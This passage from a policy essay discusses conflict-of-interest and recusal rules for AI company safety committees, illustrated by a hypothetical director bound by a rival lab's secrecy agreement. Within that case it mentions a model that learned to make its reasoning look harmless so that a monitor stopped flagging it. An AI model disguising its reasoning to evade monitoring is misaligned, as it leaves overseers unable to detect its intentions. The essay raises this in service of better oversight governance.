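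A fair rule would put the same questions to both kinds of member:

- Does the payer gain or lose from this decision?
- Could the payer stop the money because of how the member votes?
- How much of the member's income or research depends on it?

An executive's employer usually has a stake in decisions about its own models and its rivals' models, and it pays most of the executive's income. A researcher may depend heavily on a grant from a foundation with no shares in any laboratory, but the foundation gains nothing from a particular release. If the funder owns part of a laboratory, the researcher has a reason to favour that company, though critics usually suspect safety researchers of the opposite bias. The researcher should withdraw from decisions about that laboratory but could still vote on decisions about others.

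The rules give safety-minded directors some protection. Management doesn't choose the outside reviewer, a substitute fills any empty seat, and a tied vote no longer favours release. The company should also have to raise any objection to a director's known ties at appointment, so that it can't save the objection for the week of a difficult vote. Directors who want more halts could also misuse the rules by challenging colleagues with industry experience, and the same deadline would apply to their challenges.

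### One director, from nomination to vote

In a hypothetical case, an AI company nominates Judith Pell, a security researcher, to its five-member safety committee. She left a rival lab two years ago under a severance agreement that forbids her from discussing the lab's research or revealing that the agreement exists. She knows the lab used to rely on a monitor, an AI model that reads another model's reasoning and flags bad intentions. The lab dropped it after the monitored model learned to make its reasoning look harmless.

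When Pell is nominated, an ordinary questionnaire about pay, shares and family would reveal no conflict. But she can't sign the statement about secrecy, so she tells the company she needs more time and asks her former employer, a rival, for permission to disclose their agreement. The rival lets her tell the conflicts counsel that the agreement exists and covers monitoring methods, and lets counsel tell others the subject. It rejects a clause that would let her warn of a specific danger. She signs the statement with this permission attached. The outside reviewer finds her independent, except on decisions that depend on monitoring methods.

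Eight months later, the rival offers to pay Pell a delayed bonus if she extends the agreement. She reports the offer within five days. Counsel advises her to accept only if the new agreement contains the same permission, and the rival agrees to include it.

The committee then has to decide on a release whose main safeguard is the same kind of monitor that failed. Counsel compares the agenda with Pell's agreement and tells her to withdraw. She may be the best-informed member, but her colleagues couldn't test her reasons, and a director who wanted to delay a competitor could cast the same unexplained vote against release. She gives up the papers, stays out of the discussion and has no contact with staff, and the first substitute takes her seat.

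The chair tells the committee that a member has withdrawn because of a secrecy agreement about monitoring methods. Another member is ill, and the second substitute is travelling and can't be reached. The remaining four members split evenly, which blocks the release. Before the second vote, they ask outside testers to examine the monitor, which they might not have done if the chair hadn't mentioned monitoring methods. The testers may still miss the flaw because nobody can tell them what to look for.

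The register entry goes to the attorney general, whose staff can see that a former employee of a rival withdrew over monitoring. They can ask the rival what it found, although it may not have to answer. If Pell had signed the statement falsely and voted, and this had been discovered, she would have lost her seat and the board would have had to vote again, but possibly after the model was public.

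The rules kept an unexplained vote out of the decision and helped the committee see where to look, but they did not give it the warning itself. If the rival had accepted the clause about specific dangers, counsel could have told the committee that this kind of monitor had already failed elsewhere. A company cannot impose that clause on a competitor through its own board's rules, so imposing it would take an agreement among laboratories or a law.
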